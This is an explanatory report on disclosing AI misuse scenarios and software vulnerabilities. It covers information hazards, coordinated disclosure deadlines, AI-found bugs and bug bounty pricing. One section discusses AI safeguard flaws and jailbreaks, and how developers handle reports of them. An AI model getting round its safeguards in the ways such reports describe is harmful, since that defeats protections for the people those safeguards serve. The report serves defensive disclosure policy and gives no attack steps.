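# Disclosing scenarios for catastrophic misuse: information hazards and coordinated disclosure

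## What a misuse scenario is and what disclosing it means

A misuse scenario is a description of how someone could deliberately use a technology to cause harm. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) write such scenarios to decide what to test their systems for, and governments write them to decide what to prepare for. Most are routine, but a harder case arises when someone inside or outside those institutions thinks of a plausible way to cause mass harm with AI and has no sign that anyone else has thought of it. That person can say nothing, tell the developer whose system would be used, tell a government, or publish. They can also combine these options, for example by telling a developer this month and publishing a shorter version next year.

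Only some scenarios make this problem serious. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), an industry survey, AI companies write special risk frameworks for dangers with a few features in common. The model must add something over existing tools, the harm must be severe and widespread, a credible pathway must lead to it, and the effects could be immediate or irreversible. If an attacker could do just as well with a search engine, the scenario may still be frightening, but whoever found it has little to disclose about AI.

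Software security has dealt with a similar choice for decades. The CERT Coordination Center has passed reports of weaknesses between finders and software makers since 1988. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), written by staff at the center, reduces the process to two questions: "What should I do with this knowledge?" and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The person who finds a weakness asks both, as does everyone who later learns of it, and the process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". The second question covers who, what and when. For a misuse scenario, "what" is the hardest of these to answer because a scenario has several parts.

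### The parts of a scenario

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a U.S. AI Safety Institute draft for public comment, advised developers to draw up "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile identifies the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how far the model would help with each task, and the resulting harm. The developer then compares the profile with existing barriers, such as limits on access to physical materials. One capability can belong to several profiles, since a criminal group and a nation state would use automated discovery of software weaknesses in different ways. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, focuses more on the actor's starting point. Its list includes the means the actor already has, the bottleneck the model removes,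 and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise.

A misuse scenario has six parts: an actor, a goal, a tool, a series of steps, a target, and obstacles. An author can describe each part at a different level of detail. For example, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) includes a short story about Jackie, an office worker who manages a building's security robot and loses her password to an attacker.

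| Part | What the authors tell the reader | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Someone who profiles victims, and a later buyer of the password | Identity, funds, skills |
| Goal | Control of the robot | What the buyer wants it for |
| Tool | An AI system that works from Jackie's public information | Which system, and how anyone would build it |
| Steps | A personalised advert, an infected brochure, a theft, a sale | The malicious code, which a hired freelancer writes |
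| Target | Jackie, and through her the robot | Any real product or company |
| Obstacles | A robot that its maker guarantees to be hack-proof | How the code gets past the defences on her computer |

The scenario describes Jackie's afternoon in detail, down to the model train on her desk, but covers the malicious code in one clause. Readers learn that personal data can make an attack more convincing, but not how to write one. A version with the full code and no story would be more useful both to an engineer who has to fix the robot and to a thief.

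This is why the level of detail matters as much as the decision to disclose. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. His subtypes, listed in the forum post *types of information hazards*, distinguish the hazards of sharing a general idea, sharing specific data, and drawing attention to what people already know. Because the definition covers only true information, a scenario that could never work is not an information hazard.

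Different recipients also need different parts of a scenario. A developer needs the steps where its model would help. An agency that controls dangerous materials needs the steps that depend on those materials and not on the model. Householder and colleagues make the same point about software, where the people who write a fix need the details early and the people who install it can be told later. According to the NIST draft, developers may have to share some sensitive details only with national security authorities.

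### Bugs, safeguard flaws and scenarios

The usual terms for disclosing software flaws apply when someone is responsible for acting on a report. Householder and colleagues define a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if only to prove that the vulnerability exists. The finder is whoever identifies the vulnerability, and the vendor is whoever created or maintains the product. The vendor usually responds with a patch, an update that corrects the fault, but the people who run the product still have to install it. For an ordinary software bug, the finder therefore knows whom to tell, and the vendor can reproduce the problem and check that the fix works.

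AI systems also have bugs of this kind in the code around the model, but they have a different sort of weakness too. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the word "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. A safeguard flaw is, more narrowly, a weakness in the measures that stop an AI system from giving harmful help. Developers and security researchers often call a technique that exploits one a jailbreak.

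Safeguard flaws are harder to define than software bugs because everyone expects a model to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is close to worthless, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for new training data. A report that describes an easy, repeatable way round the filter is worth acting on. In cases between these, the finder and vendor can disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. Fixing a flaw is also less straightforward, since it may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Most consumer models run on the developer's own servers, so outsiders cannot easily see which version they tested or reproduce the problem later.

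Even so, safeguard flaws have an owner, and British officials have found the comparison with software useful. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far it goes in UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. In a blog post covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, staff of the two agencies thought that new bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help as vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, is less satisfied with how developers respond to reports. His organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading developers before release, and he reports that they listen but dispute severity and set their own timetables for repairs.

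A misuse scenario may have no single owner responsible for fixing it. Public harm often takes a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. The rest may need physical infrastructure, a means of distribution, or other complicated physical work. NIST adds that existing controls on physical materials may matter substantially more to the real risk than anything about the model. The developer can make its system refuse, a supplier can check its customers, and a health ministry can stock medicines, but none of them can prevent the scenario alone. Faults in a shared technical standard are a partial counterpart in software, because every vendor that followed the standard must write its own fix, though each can at least see that the faulty product is its own.

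A scenario is also difficult to validate, unlike an exploit, which a vendor can run on a test machine. Nobody can responsibly carry out a mass-casualty plan to see whether it works, and according to the NIST draft, even realistically emulating a malicious actor may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. The recipient has to rely on expertise to judge the report, and that expertise may be scarce or secret.

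These categories overlap in practice. A single scenario may depend on a bug in one product and a safeguard flaw in another. Its finder can then report each flaw to that product's owner without describing the whole scenario. Reporting systems are least prepared to handle the rest of the scenario.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and recorded what each accepted. Its closest term for a scenario is "hazard", a set of conditions that may lead to a harmful event. It defines "vulnerability" in the same words but assigns that term to security professionals and "hazard" to safety engineers, so the distinction partly depends on profession. Five of the 12 systems accepted hazards: four databases of AI incidents and flaws, and Mozilla's 0DIN programme. The four forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accepted only vulnerabilities or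 incidents. All five systems that accepted hazards also allowed public disclosure, which offers little reassurance to someone worried that the idea will spread. Apart from occasional contests, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge, a person with only a scenario had no obvious form for reporting it to a leading developer.

### From full publication to silence

Householder and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure for a software vulnerability. Under full disclosure, the finder releases everything, typically with working exploit code and sometimes without warning the vendor. Under limited disclosure, the public learns enough to take precautions, but the finder holds back technical details to give the vendor time to fix the problem. Under private disclosure, the vendor tells only its own customers. With no disclosure, nobody shares the information. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure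 (CVD), the finder reports privately and publication follows later by agreement or deadline, so the process moves from no disclosure towards full disclosure as the fix progresses.

Full disclosure of a vulnerability lets customers protect themselves and put pressure on the vendor, and it lets other researchers check the claim. Those who stay silent hope that attackers will not make the same discovery. Householder and colleagues concede that it is hard to establish how often that hope is justified, because vulnerabilities that stay secret leave no public data. The same lack of data affects any claim about misuse scenarios that people chose to keep secret.

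The grades fit a misuse scenario less well, for two reasons. The first is that private disclosure of a scenario comes with no customer list, so the finder has to choose the recipients. A scenario that no single party can fix may need many of them. Each added recipient raises the risk of a leak, so the scenarios that most need wide consultation are also the hardest to keep private. If each of *n* recipients independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an illustrative *p* of 2 percent, the risk is 2 percent for one recipient and about 33 percent for 20.

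The other reason is the lack of a patch. Householder and colleagues warn that telling the public about a problem without telling them what to do about it can favour the attacker until a remedy exists. For most bugs, that period ends when the vendor releases a fix and users install it. For a scenario that only new laws, equipment or habits would block, it could last for years, and publication may never become clearly safe. Limited disclosure has the same problem, because it depends on readers being able to take some precaution.

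### The 2018 report and its questions

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the source of Jackie's story, grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017 and was published a year later by 26 authors from universities, OpenAI and several policy groups. It is an early case of researchers publishing misuse scenarios while openly asking how much their field should publish. Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. Their scenarios covered digital, physical and political security. Some were single lines in a list, and others were short stories, including one about a worldwide ransomware epidemic and one about a cleaning robot that assassinates a finance minister. They cautioned that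 the scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", and defended the analysis by arguing that people can prevent or mitigate risks they have examined.

As part of a research agenda, the same authors asked whether AI needed its own procedures for reporting vulnerabilities confidentially. They also asked whether researchers should withhold or delay some findings for security reasons, as computer security researchers already did while a vendor prepared a fix, and whether they could share certain results only with selected people and organisations that met security and ethical standards. They warned that misuse should not become an excuse for commercially motivated secrecy, and said that anyone who restricts publication should explain why in public.

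The questions concern research results and vulnerabilities, and a scenario with no new result fits neither category very well. The closest advice for someone who has such a scenario is the recommendation that researchers reach out to "relevant actors" when they can foresee a harmful application. The recommendation leaves others to work out who those actors are and how much to tell them.

Brundage and colleagues thought that limits on the spread of AI code would not fully succeed on their own, because compliance would be imperfect and well-resourced attackers could resort to espionage. They still thought a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable people. They gave the recent example of face-swapped "deepfake" videos, which spread on Reddit in late 2017. After heavy press coverage, Reddit and other sites began to crack down on discussion of the technique. Brundage and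 colleagues judged that this probably slowed its spread somewhat, at least among less sophisticated users. They did not measure this effect, and the technique was already public when the crackdown began, so the case is weak evidence about what earlier restraint could have done.

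## How software vulnerabilities are reported, fixed and published

Coordinated disclosure works best while only the finder and the vendor know about a flaw. In 2026, AI tools made it much more likely that someone else also knew, and several organisations that report many flaws rewrote their rules.

### One flaw from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that a damaged picture file can crash a popular image viewer, and suspects that an attacker could use the crash to take over the computer. Householder and colleagues describe five roles in what happens next. The researcher is the finder, and the viewer's maker is the vendor. The reporter is whoever tells the vendor, in this case also the researcher. A hospital that runs the viewer is a deployer, since its staff have to install the fix. A coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center, passes reports between the parties,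 though many cases don't involve one. The same organisation can play several roles, and the CERT center has played all five. Finders don't need training; a five-year-old in San Diego got into his father's Xbox account by holding down the space bar.

The researcher describes the crash in enough detail for the vendor to repeat it, and sends the report privately. The vendor's staff check that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. Householder and colleagues advise them to assume that anyone who took the trouble to write means well, but to check the report anyway, because reporters misjudge the impact of what they find and an adversary may send a report to probe or distract the company. If the report is valid, engineers write and test a fix. When they cannot produce one quickly, they can sometimes tell users how to avoid the danger in the meantime. In 2004, for example, the CERT center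 advised users of the most popular web browser to switch to a different one, which caused some controversy.

The researcher and the vendor keep the flaw private during this work, a period known as the embargo. The vendor then releases the patch with a public notice, usually under an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue of known flaws. Some of the hospital's machines will get the patch much sooner than others. In the CERT guide's example, a doctor's desktop computer may be updated long before the MRI scanner whose data she is reading.

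Releasing a patch reveals information about the flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what changed. Some finders therefore hold back the technical details for a few more weeks while users update. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, followed a *90+30 policy* from 2021 until November 2026. It gave a vendor 90 days to release a patch, then published the details 30 days after the patch to give users time to install it. If the image viewer's vendor released its patch on day 47, Project Zero would publish the details on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero published anyway, unless the vendor had asked for a grace period and could finish within 14 more days. When attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days to release a patch instead of 90.

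The procedure gets harder when the faulty code is not the vendor's own. If the viewer's picture-reading code comes from a free library that 50 other vendors also use, those vendors need to be told about the flaw too, and any of them could leak it. Householder and colleagues recommend using a coordinator in such cases, and also when the reporter lacks experience or time, the parties are in dispute, or the flaw affects important infrastructure.

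### Why finders set deadlines

Those steps do not oblige the vendor to finish. Full disclosure puts pressure on the vendor, but its opponents argued that publishing a vulnerability before it was fixed exposed users to attack, so the vendor should choose the publication date. According to Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025), Google's researchers let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. A deadline is a compromise between the two positions because the vendor gets time to prepare a fix before publication but cannot delay publication indefinitely.

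By July 2025 Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a patch. It counts the other 95.5 percent as fixed under deadline, including those fixed during a 14-day grace period. Since the grace period was introduced in February 2015, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws, or about 85 percent, within 90 days. They fixed another 238, about four in five of those still open, in the next 14 days. Vendors therefore appear to work to the deadline, although Project Zero granted the extension only to those that had committed to finishing within it.

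It is harder to tell whether deadlines make vendors faster. Project Zero reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40 percent over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team chose both examples itself and offers no comparison with similar flaws that had no deadline, so the vendors may have improved for other reasons.

In a 2020 trial, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days both to write a patch and to get users to install it, hoping they would release patches earlier. Tim Willis of Project Zero, quoted in The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period*, saw no "significant shift in patch development timelines". Vendors seem to respond much more to a deadline they could publicly miss than to encouragement to finish before it.

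Project Zero argued in 2025 that publishing an unfixed flaw made little short-term difference to attackers. A typical report covers only one of the flaws that a working attack has to combine, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably find a substitute for that flaw. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. On this view, getting faster patches for everyone justifies the small risk from publishing a few unfixed flaws. The argument depends on attacks taking a lot of work to build, and AI has since reduced that work.

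The team has also extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors, which stayed under embargo for 216 days.

### How often people follow the procedure

In a survey by a working group of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cited by Householder and colleagues, 92 percent of researchers said they took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. That figure would include a researcher who coordinated once and published everything else immediately. Sixty percent said that the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor. Only 15 percent expected a bounty, but 70 percent expected regular updates on their report, and those who gave up on the process often blamed unmet expectations.

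*An empirical study on vulnerability disclosure management of open source software systems*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, traced 21,501 flaws from 2017 to 2023 in projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. About 56 percent of the flaws went through coordinated disclosure and 38 percent through full disclosure. In a survey of 770 practitioners for the same study, 81 percent preferred coordinated disclosure and 7 percent preferred full disclosure.

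Some of this gap comes from a lack of guidance for reporters. Sixty-two percent of the projects gave no guidance on handling vulnerabilities, and a reporter who cannot find a private address may post the flaw in the project's public list of issues. People had publicly discussed 42 percent of the flaws before their formal disclosure. For 34 percent of the flaws, maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) put the fix straight into the project's main code with a message that described the security problem, so anyone watching the project could learn about it early.

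Practitioners may also support coordinated disclosure more in principle than in detail. Only 57 percent thought public discussion should wait until the CVE entry was out, which is most of what the procedure requires of them. The study covers only flaws with a CVE entry and a link to GitHub, about 13 percent of its initial entries, so it would miss a flaw that a vendor fixed quietly and never announced. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a time limit to coordinated disclosure, after which the public would learn of an unpatched flaw. But they found that unfixed public reports were most common in small projects with little activity, where a deadline may pass without anyone responding.

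### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

An embargo protects users only while nobody hostile knows about the flaw. Householder and colleagues warn that anything one person can find another can find too, and that the other finder may not tell anyone. A simple model shows how this risk grows with time. Suppose that other people find the flaw at a constant average rate λ, independently of each other. Divide the embargo, of length T, into *n* short intervals. The chance of a discovery in any one interval is about λT/*n*, so the chance of none in the whole period is (1 − λT/*n*)^*n*. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT). The chance that at least one other party finds the flaw during the embargo is therefore

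1 − e^(−λT).

If the rate of rediscovery (λ) is assumed to be 0.1 a year and the embargo (T) lasts 90 days, then λT is 0.1 × 90/365, or about 0.025, and the chance of rediscovery during the embargo is about 2.4 percent. If the assumed rate is right, a vendor could take the full 90 days at little risk.

A case from 2026 leads to a very different answer. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that let anyone complete a purchase at an online store without paying. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, reported it to the store in April. The store told him that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Ten earlier reports in 42 days give a rate of about 0.24 a day, and at that rate the chance of 30 days passing without another finder is e^(−7.1), or less than 0.1 percent. Anand chose this case to illustrate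 how crowded the search for flaws had become, and most flaws almost certainly attract far fewer finders.

The table gives the chance of at least one rediscovery for both cases and for a rate in between.

| Rate of rediscovery | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year (assumed) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 1.5 a year (assumed) | 2.8% | 12% | 22% | 31% |
| 10 in six weeks (selected case) | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

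The middle rate is 15 times the lowest. Google reports in *Expanding Transparency* that it receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. This makes a large rise in the rate for a typical flaw plausible, though it may be less than 15-fold, because duplicates also increase when people send in more reports overall. The risk depends only on the rate λ multiplied by the embargo length T, so cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 offsets at most a threefold rise in the rate.

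The model assumes a constant rate of discovery, but discoveries come in bursts. A worker who sorts incoming reports told Anand that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, near-identical reports follow within days. A constant rate will understate the risk during a burst and overstate it afterwards. The model also counts all finders, though only hostile ones pose a danger. If one finder in 100 were hostile, the rate in Anand's case would give about a 7 percent chance of a hostile discovery in 30 days. Nobody knows the true share, because hostile finders do not send in reports.

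### New rules in 2026

The problem appeared early in Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's servers. In late April 2026 a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw that gave attackers full control of nearly every version of Linux since 2017. The team had found it with a one-hour AI scan. A week later the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed another flaw, Dirty Frag. He had negotiated a five-day embargo so that the groups that package Linux for users could prepare patches together. According to The Decoder, the embargo lasted only hours, because others had independently found and published the same class of flaw. No version of Linux had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

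An embargo binds only the people who agree to it, so nobody in this account broke a promise. The timing may have been unlucky, because the publicity around Copy Fail could have led other researchers to examine similar code. Even so, five days is very short for an embargo by the standards of the old rules, and this one failed on the first day.

According to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026), Linux developers responded by immediately publishing reports that looked AI-generated, reasoning that attackers probably already knew about anything an AI could find. Michael Catanzaro, who tracked security reports for the desktop software project GNOME, thought this was too harsh on maintainers, who might rush out a bad fix. He instead cut GNOME's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for reports from 1 August 2026. AI was only part of the reason.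 GNOME's maintainers tended either to fix a flaw within a few weeks or to leave it until the deadline, so the longer period had achieved little.

#### Project Zero and Anthropic

Project Zero followed in November, when Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. The table shows when the details of the image viewer's flaw would be published under each rule, depending on when the vendor released its patch.

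| Rule | Patch on day 20 | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90+30 (until November 2026) | Day 50 | Day 77 | Day 113 |
| 90 days (from 13 November 2026) | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 60 days (from February 2027) | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60, before the patch |
| 30 days (from January 2028) | Day 30 | Day 30, before the patch | Day 30, before the patch |

The first step gives vendors that act promptly a longer period of secrecy than they had before. The larger change is that users are no longer guaranteed 30 days to install a patch before the details are published. Silvanovich argues that this period had become misleading, because attackers with AI tools can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anand had used a language model to turn patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. That was one experienced analyst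 working on one product, so it shows what is possible but is weak evidence of what most attackers do.

Workload was another reason for the fixed date. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer argue with each vendor about whether a fix is complete. A fixed date makes those arguments unnecessary. The team kept a few exceptions, including for flaws that attackers are already using, and may still grant rare extensions for hardware.

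The vendors that Project Zero consulted objected to an immediate cut. They warned that it would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while companies were still improving their processes, and that some vendors would give up on a deadline they could not meet. They also thought engineers would fix flaws that had a deadline before more serious ones that had none. The gradual schedule addresses the first two objections better than the third. Project Zero had previously suggested that if more finders set deadlines, vendors would have to rank flaws by impact. That may be true, but a vendor with more urgent flaws than its engineers could fix in time would still miss some deadlines.

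Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set shorter deadlines for the flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. The full rules are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. From 1 January 2027, vendors have 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, down from 90. They have seven days if attackers are using the flaw. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If nobody replies to a report within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take it to an outside coordinator. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another".

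Anthropic and Project Zero gave similar reasons for acting, but they disagree about the period after a patch is released. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days before it publishes full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. Project Zero thinks attackers will already have those details. Which is right depends on how many attackers can do what Anand did, and neither has published a figure for that.

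The other disagreement is about whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because a serious flaw is no more likely to be found than a minor one. But expected harm also depends on a flaw's impact, so a serious flaw is both more valuable to fix quickly and more dangerous to publish unfixed. Severity may therefore be a good guide to what engineers should fix first, but it is a poor guide to when the embargo should end. Anthropic's severity-based deadline also has a practical weakness, because the company generally defers to maintainers who disagree with it about severity, and a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a flaw as medium.

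#### OpenAI's plan and Gold Eagle

By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines open-ended by default, because the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, that would take longer to fix. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a more detailed procedure for critical flaws in software that many products share, after a two-month effort to deal with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The security firm Calif had found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, had independently found both.

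Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* sets out the plan's five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, write a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get early warning. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example, or a distributor might adapt the fix for older versions.
3. The group brings in governments.
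4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Whether an organisation hears about a flaw early depends on how far it can protect others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each recipient gets only the information it needs for its job, and maintainers make the final decision. The group would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked or attackers began to use it.

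Project Zero does nearly the opposite. By default, it refuses to share reports with third parties, even those the flaw affects, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. OpenAI accepts some risk of leaks so that more defenders are ready on the day of release. Project Zero's approach is probably better for the image viewer, which can update itself. The case for early warning is stronger for PHP, which runs on servers that many separate companies maintain. Two months is twice the deadline that Project Zero will apply from 2028. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long these periods should last and how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak.

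The US government has taken on part of the coordinator's job. Executive Order 14409 led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI finds. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run it together, and companies take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them and merges duplicates, which would have spared Anand's online store from sorting through 11 versions of the same report. It then helps decide which flaws need attention first and passes the results to vendors, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Disclosure goes through VINCE, CISA's existing platform for coordinated disclosure, and people with ordinary reports should still submit them there directly.

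A 2015 law gives legal protection to companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The summary advised companies to check whether the law covered their work with Gold Eagle and, if not, to seek protection in contracts. A clearinghouse gathers many unfixed flaws in one place, so a leak from it could do more damage than a leak from a single vendor.

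### Whether maintainers can keep up

All these changes assume that someone is available to write the fixes. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted by ITPro, predicted that under Project Zero's new policy maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". By then, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. A shorter deadline does little to help a project that receives more reports than it can handle. If volunteers can fix four flaws a month and receive six, they will have 24 unfixed flaws after a year, and a new report will wait six months, longer than any deadline from 30 to 90 days.

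Anthropic's own figures give some support to this worry. Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with its most capable models, had claimed 37,966 findings by 2 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck analysed the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public register. After he removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained, of which the register listed 217, about 4 percent, as fixed. Maintainers had had little time to fix many of these, because Anthropic had added 4,613 findings after September. But the register gained only 15 fixes over the same period.

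Part of the delay was on Anthropic's side. In October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. It then released a tool that lets maintainers scan their own projects and sort the results, and it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Both steps shift the checking, and the delay it causes, from Anthropic's staff to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen of those described no vulnerability, and six described minor ones.

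Silvanovich replied to the critics that volunteers were already meeting the new deadline. She wrote that volunteer projects took under 30 days to fix each flaw that Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys said that attackers had never agreed to wait 30 days. In its policy, Anthropic promises to do more of the work itself, with human review of most reports and a suggested patch where possible, and to send reports at a pace that each project can sustain. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic also gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline.

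Silvanovich's figure is the best evidence that 30 days is feasible, but it comes from unusually good reports. She says that the policy assumes reports of Project Zero's standard and that vendors may reasonably treat poorer ones differently. A volunteer who can fix a well-described flaw in a week may still spend most of that week working out which of 40 reports are real. Milenkovic is right that attackers will not wait, which is a reason to want faster fixes, but projects still need people to write them.

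GNOME had a shorter deadline, but by the summer it had no one to take over enforcing it from Catanzaro. He described security tracking as "largely a secretarial duty" and announced that he would stop taking new reports on 1 November 2026, after more than five years. Help Net Security reported in July that no one else was doing the job and that he had offered to train a replacement.

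## How bug bounties set prizes and what severity of bugs they buy

Most finders do not expect payment, but many large vendors offer it. A bug bounty programme invites outsiders to look for flaws in a product and pays for valid reports, usually more for severe flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to Netscape in 1995. In 2023 Google's programmes paid 632 researchers from 68 countries, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). These programmes record what they pay and what they receive, so they provide some of the few hard numbers on what money can buy in security.

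### From report to payment

Suppose the damaged picture that crashed the image viewer also crashes Google's Chrome browser, because both use the same free library to read pictures. Under the rules in Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, a flaw in somebody else's library is eligible for a reward if the researcher shows that an attacker can reach the faulty code in Chrome. A researcher who has also offered the flaw to an exploit broker, a dealer who buys flaws for use in attacks, gets nothing.

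An engineer then checks the report, a step known as triage. The report must be "actionable", with a small test file or other evidence that lets the engineer confirm the crash. A report that only points to a possible fault in the code gets a lower priority and may earn little or nothing. The engineer also checks for duplicates, because only the first actionable report can earn a reward, even if a vaguer one arrived earlier. A report also earns nothing if one of Google's own fuzzers, programs that feed software damaged input until it breaks, finds the flaw within 48 hours of the report.

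Once engineers have fixed the flaw, a panel sets the payment according to the potential harm and the quality of the report. A patch that Chrome's engineers use adds $500 to $2,000. The researcher may also earn more by sending a working exploit later, preferably within six weeks. A researcher who disagrees with the panel's decision can ask for a review. Some programmes also publish penalties. Google's programme for mobile apps pays half the listed reward for a low-quality report, according to SecurityWeek.

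Most reports never get that far. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used the internal records of its main programme, where most reports did not lead to any product bug. They also reproduce the programme's reward tables from before and after July 2024, when Google raised its prizes. Some of the maximum rewards were:

| Kind of flaw | Most sensitive applications | Normal applications | Lowest-priority applications |
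|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can run code on Google's servers | $31,337, then $101,010 | $31,337, then $75,000 | $1,337–$5,000, unchanged |
| Attacker gets unrestricted access to files or a database | $13,337, then $75,000 | $13,337, then $50,000 | $1,337–$5,000, unchanged |
| Attacker can run code on a user's side, such as in the browser | $7,500, then $20,000 | $3,133.70, then $10,000 | $100, then $200 |

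The prize for a flaw can depend more on its location than its type. Since July 2024, Google has offered up to $101,010 for an attack that runs code on its servers in the most sensitive applications, and up to $5,000 in the least important ones. Google set the previous maximum in March 2017, raising it from $20,000, according to eSecurity Planet's *How Much is a Google Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Worth?* (2017).

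Chromium admits that even the new prizes may be lower than what a broker would pay, but points to other benefits of reporting to Chrome, including public credit and the knowledge that nobody will use the flaw against activists or dissidents. According to Wang and colleagues, brokers offer orders of magnitude more, but for a much narrower selection of flaws. Bounties therefore depend partly on researchers who prefer to report flaws to the people who can fix them.

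### How severity is scored and why graders disagree

Many vendors and databases grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which an international association of security teams maintains. In version 3.1, a grader answers eight questions, such as how an attacker reaches the product, whether the victim has to do anything, and what the attacker can read, change or shut down. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and anything from 9.0 is critical. The picture flaw could get any of these grades, depending on how the grader answers three of the questions:

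| What the grader believes | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The user must open a file on the computer, and the program only crashes | 5.5 | Medium |
| The user must open a file on the computer, and the attacker takes control | 7.8 | High |
| The user must visit a web page, and the attacker takes control | 8.8 | High |
| The picture loads over the network without any action by the user, and the attacker takes control | 9.8 | Critical |

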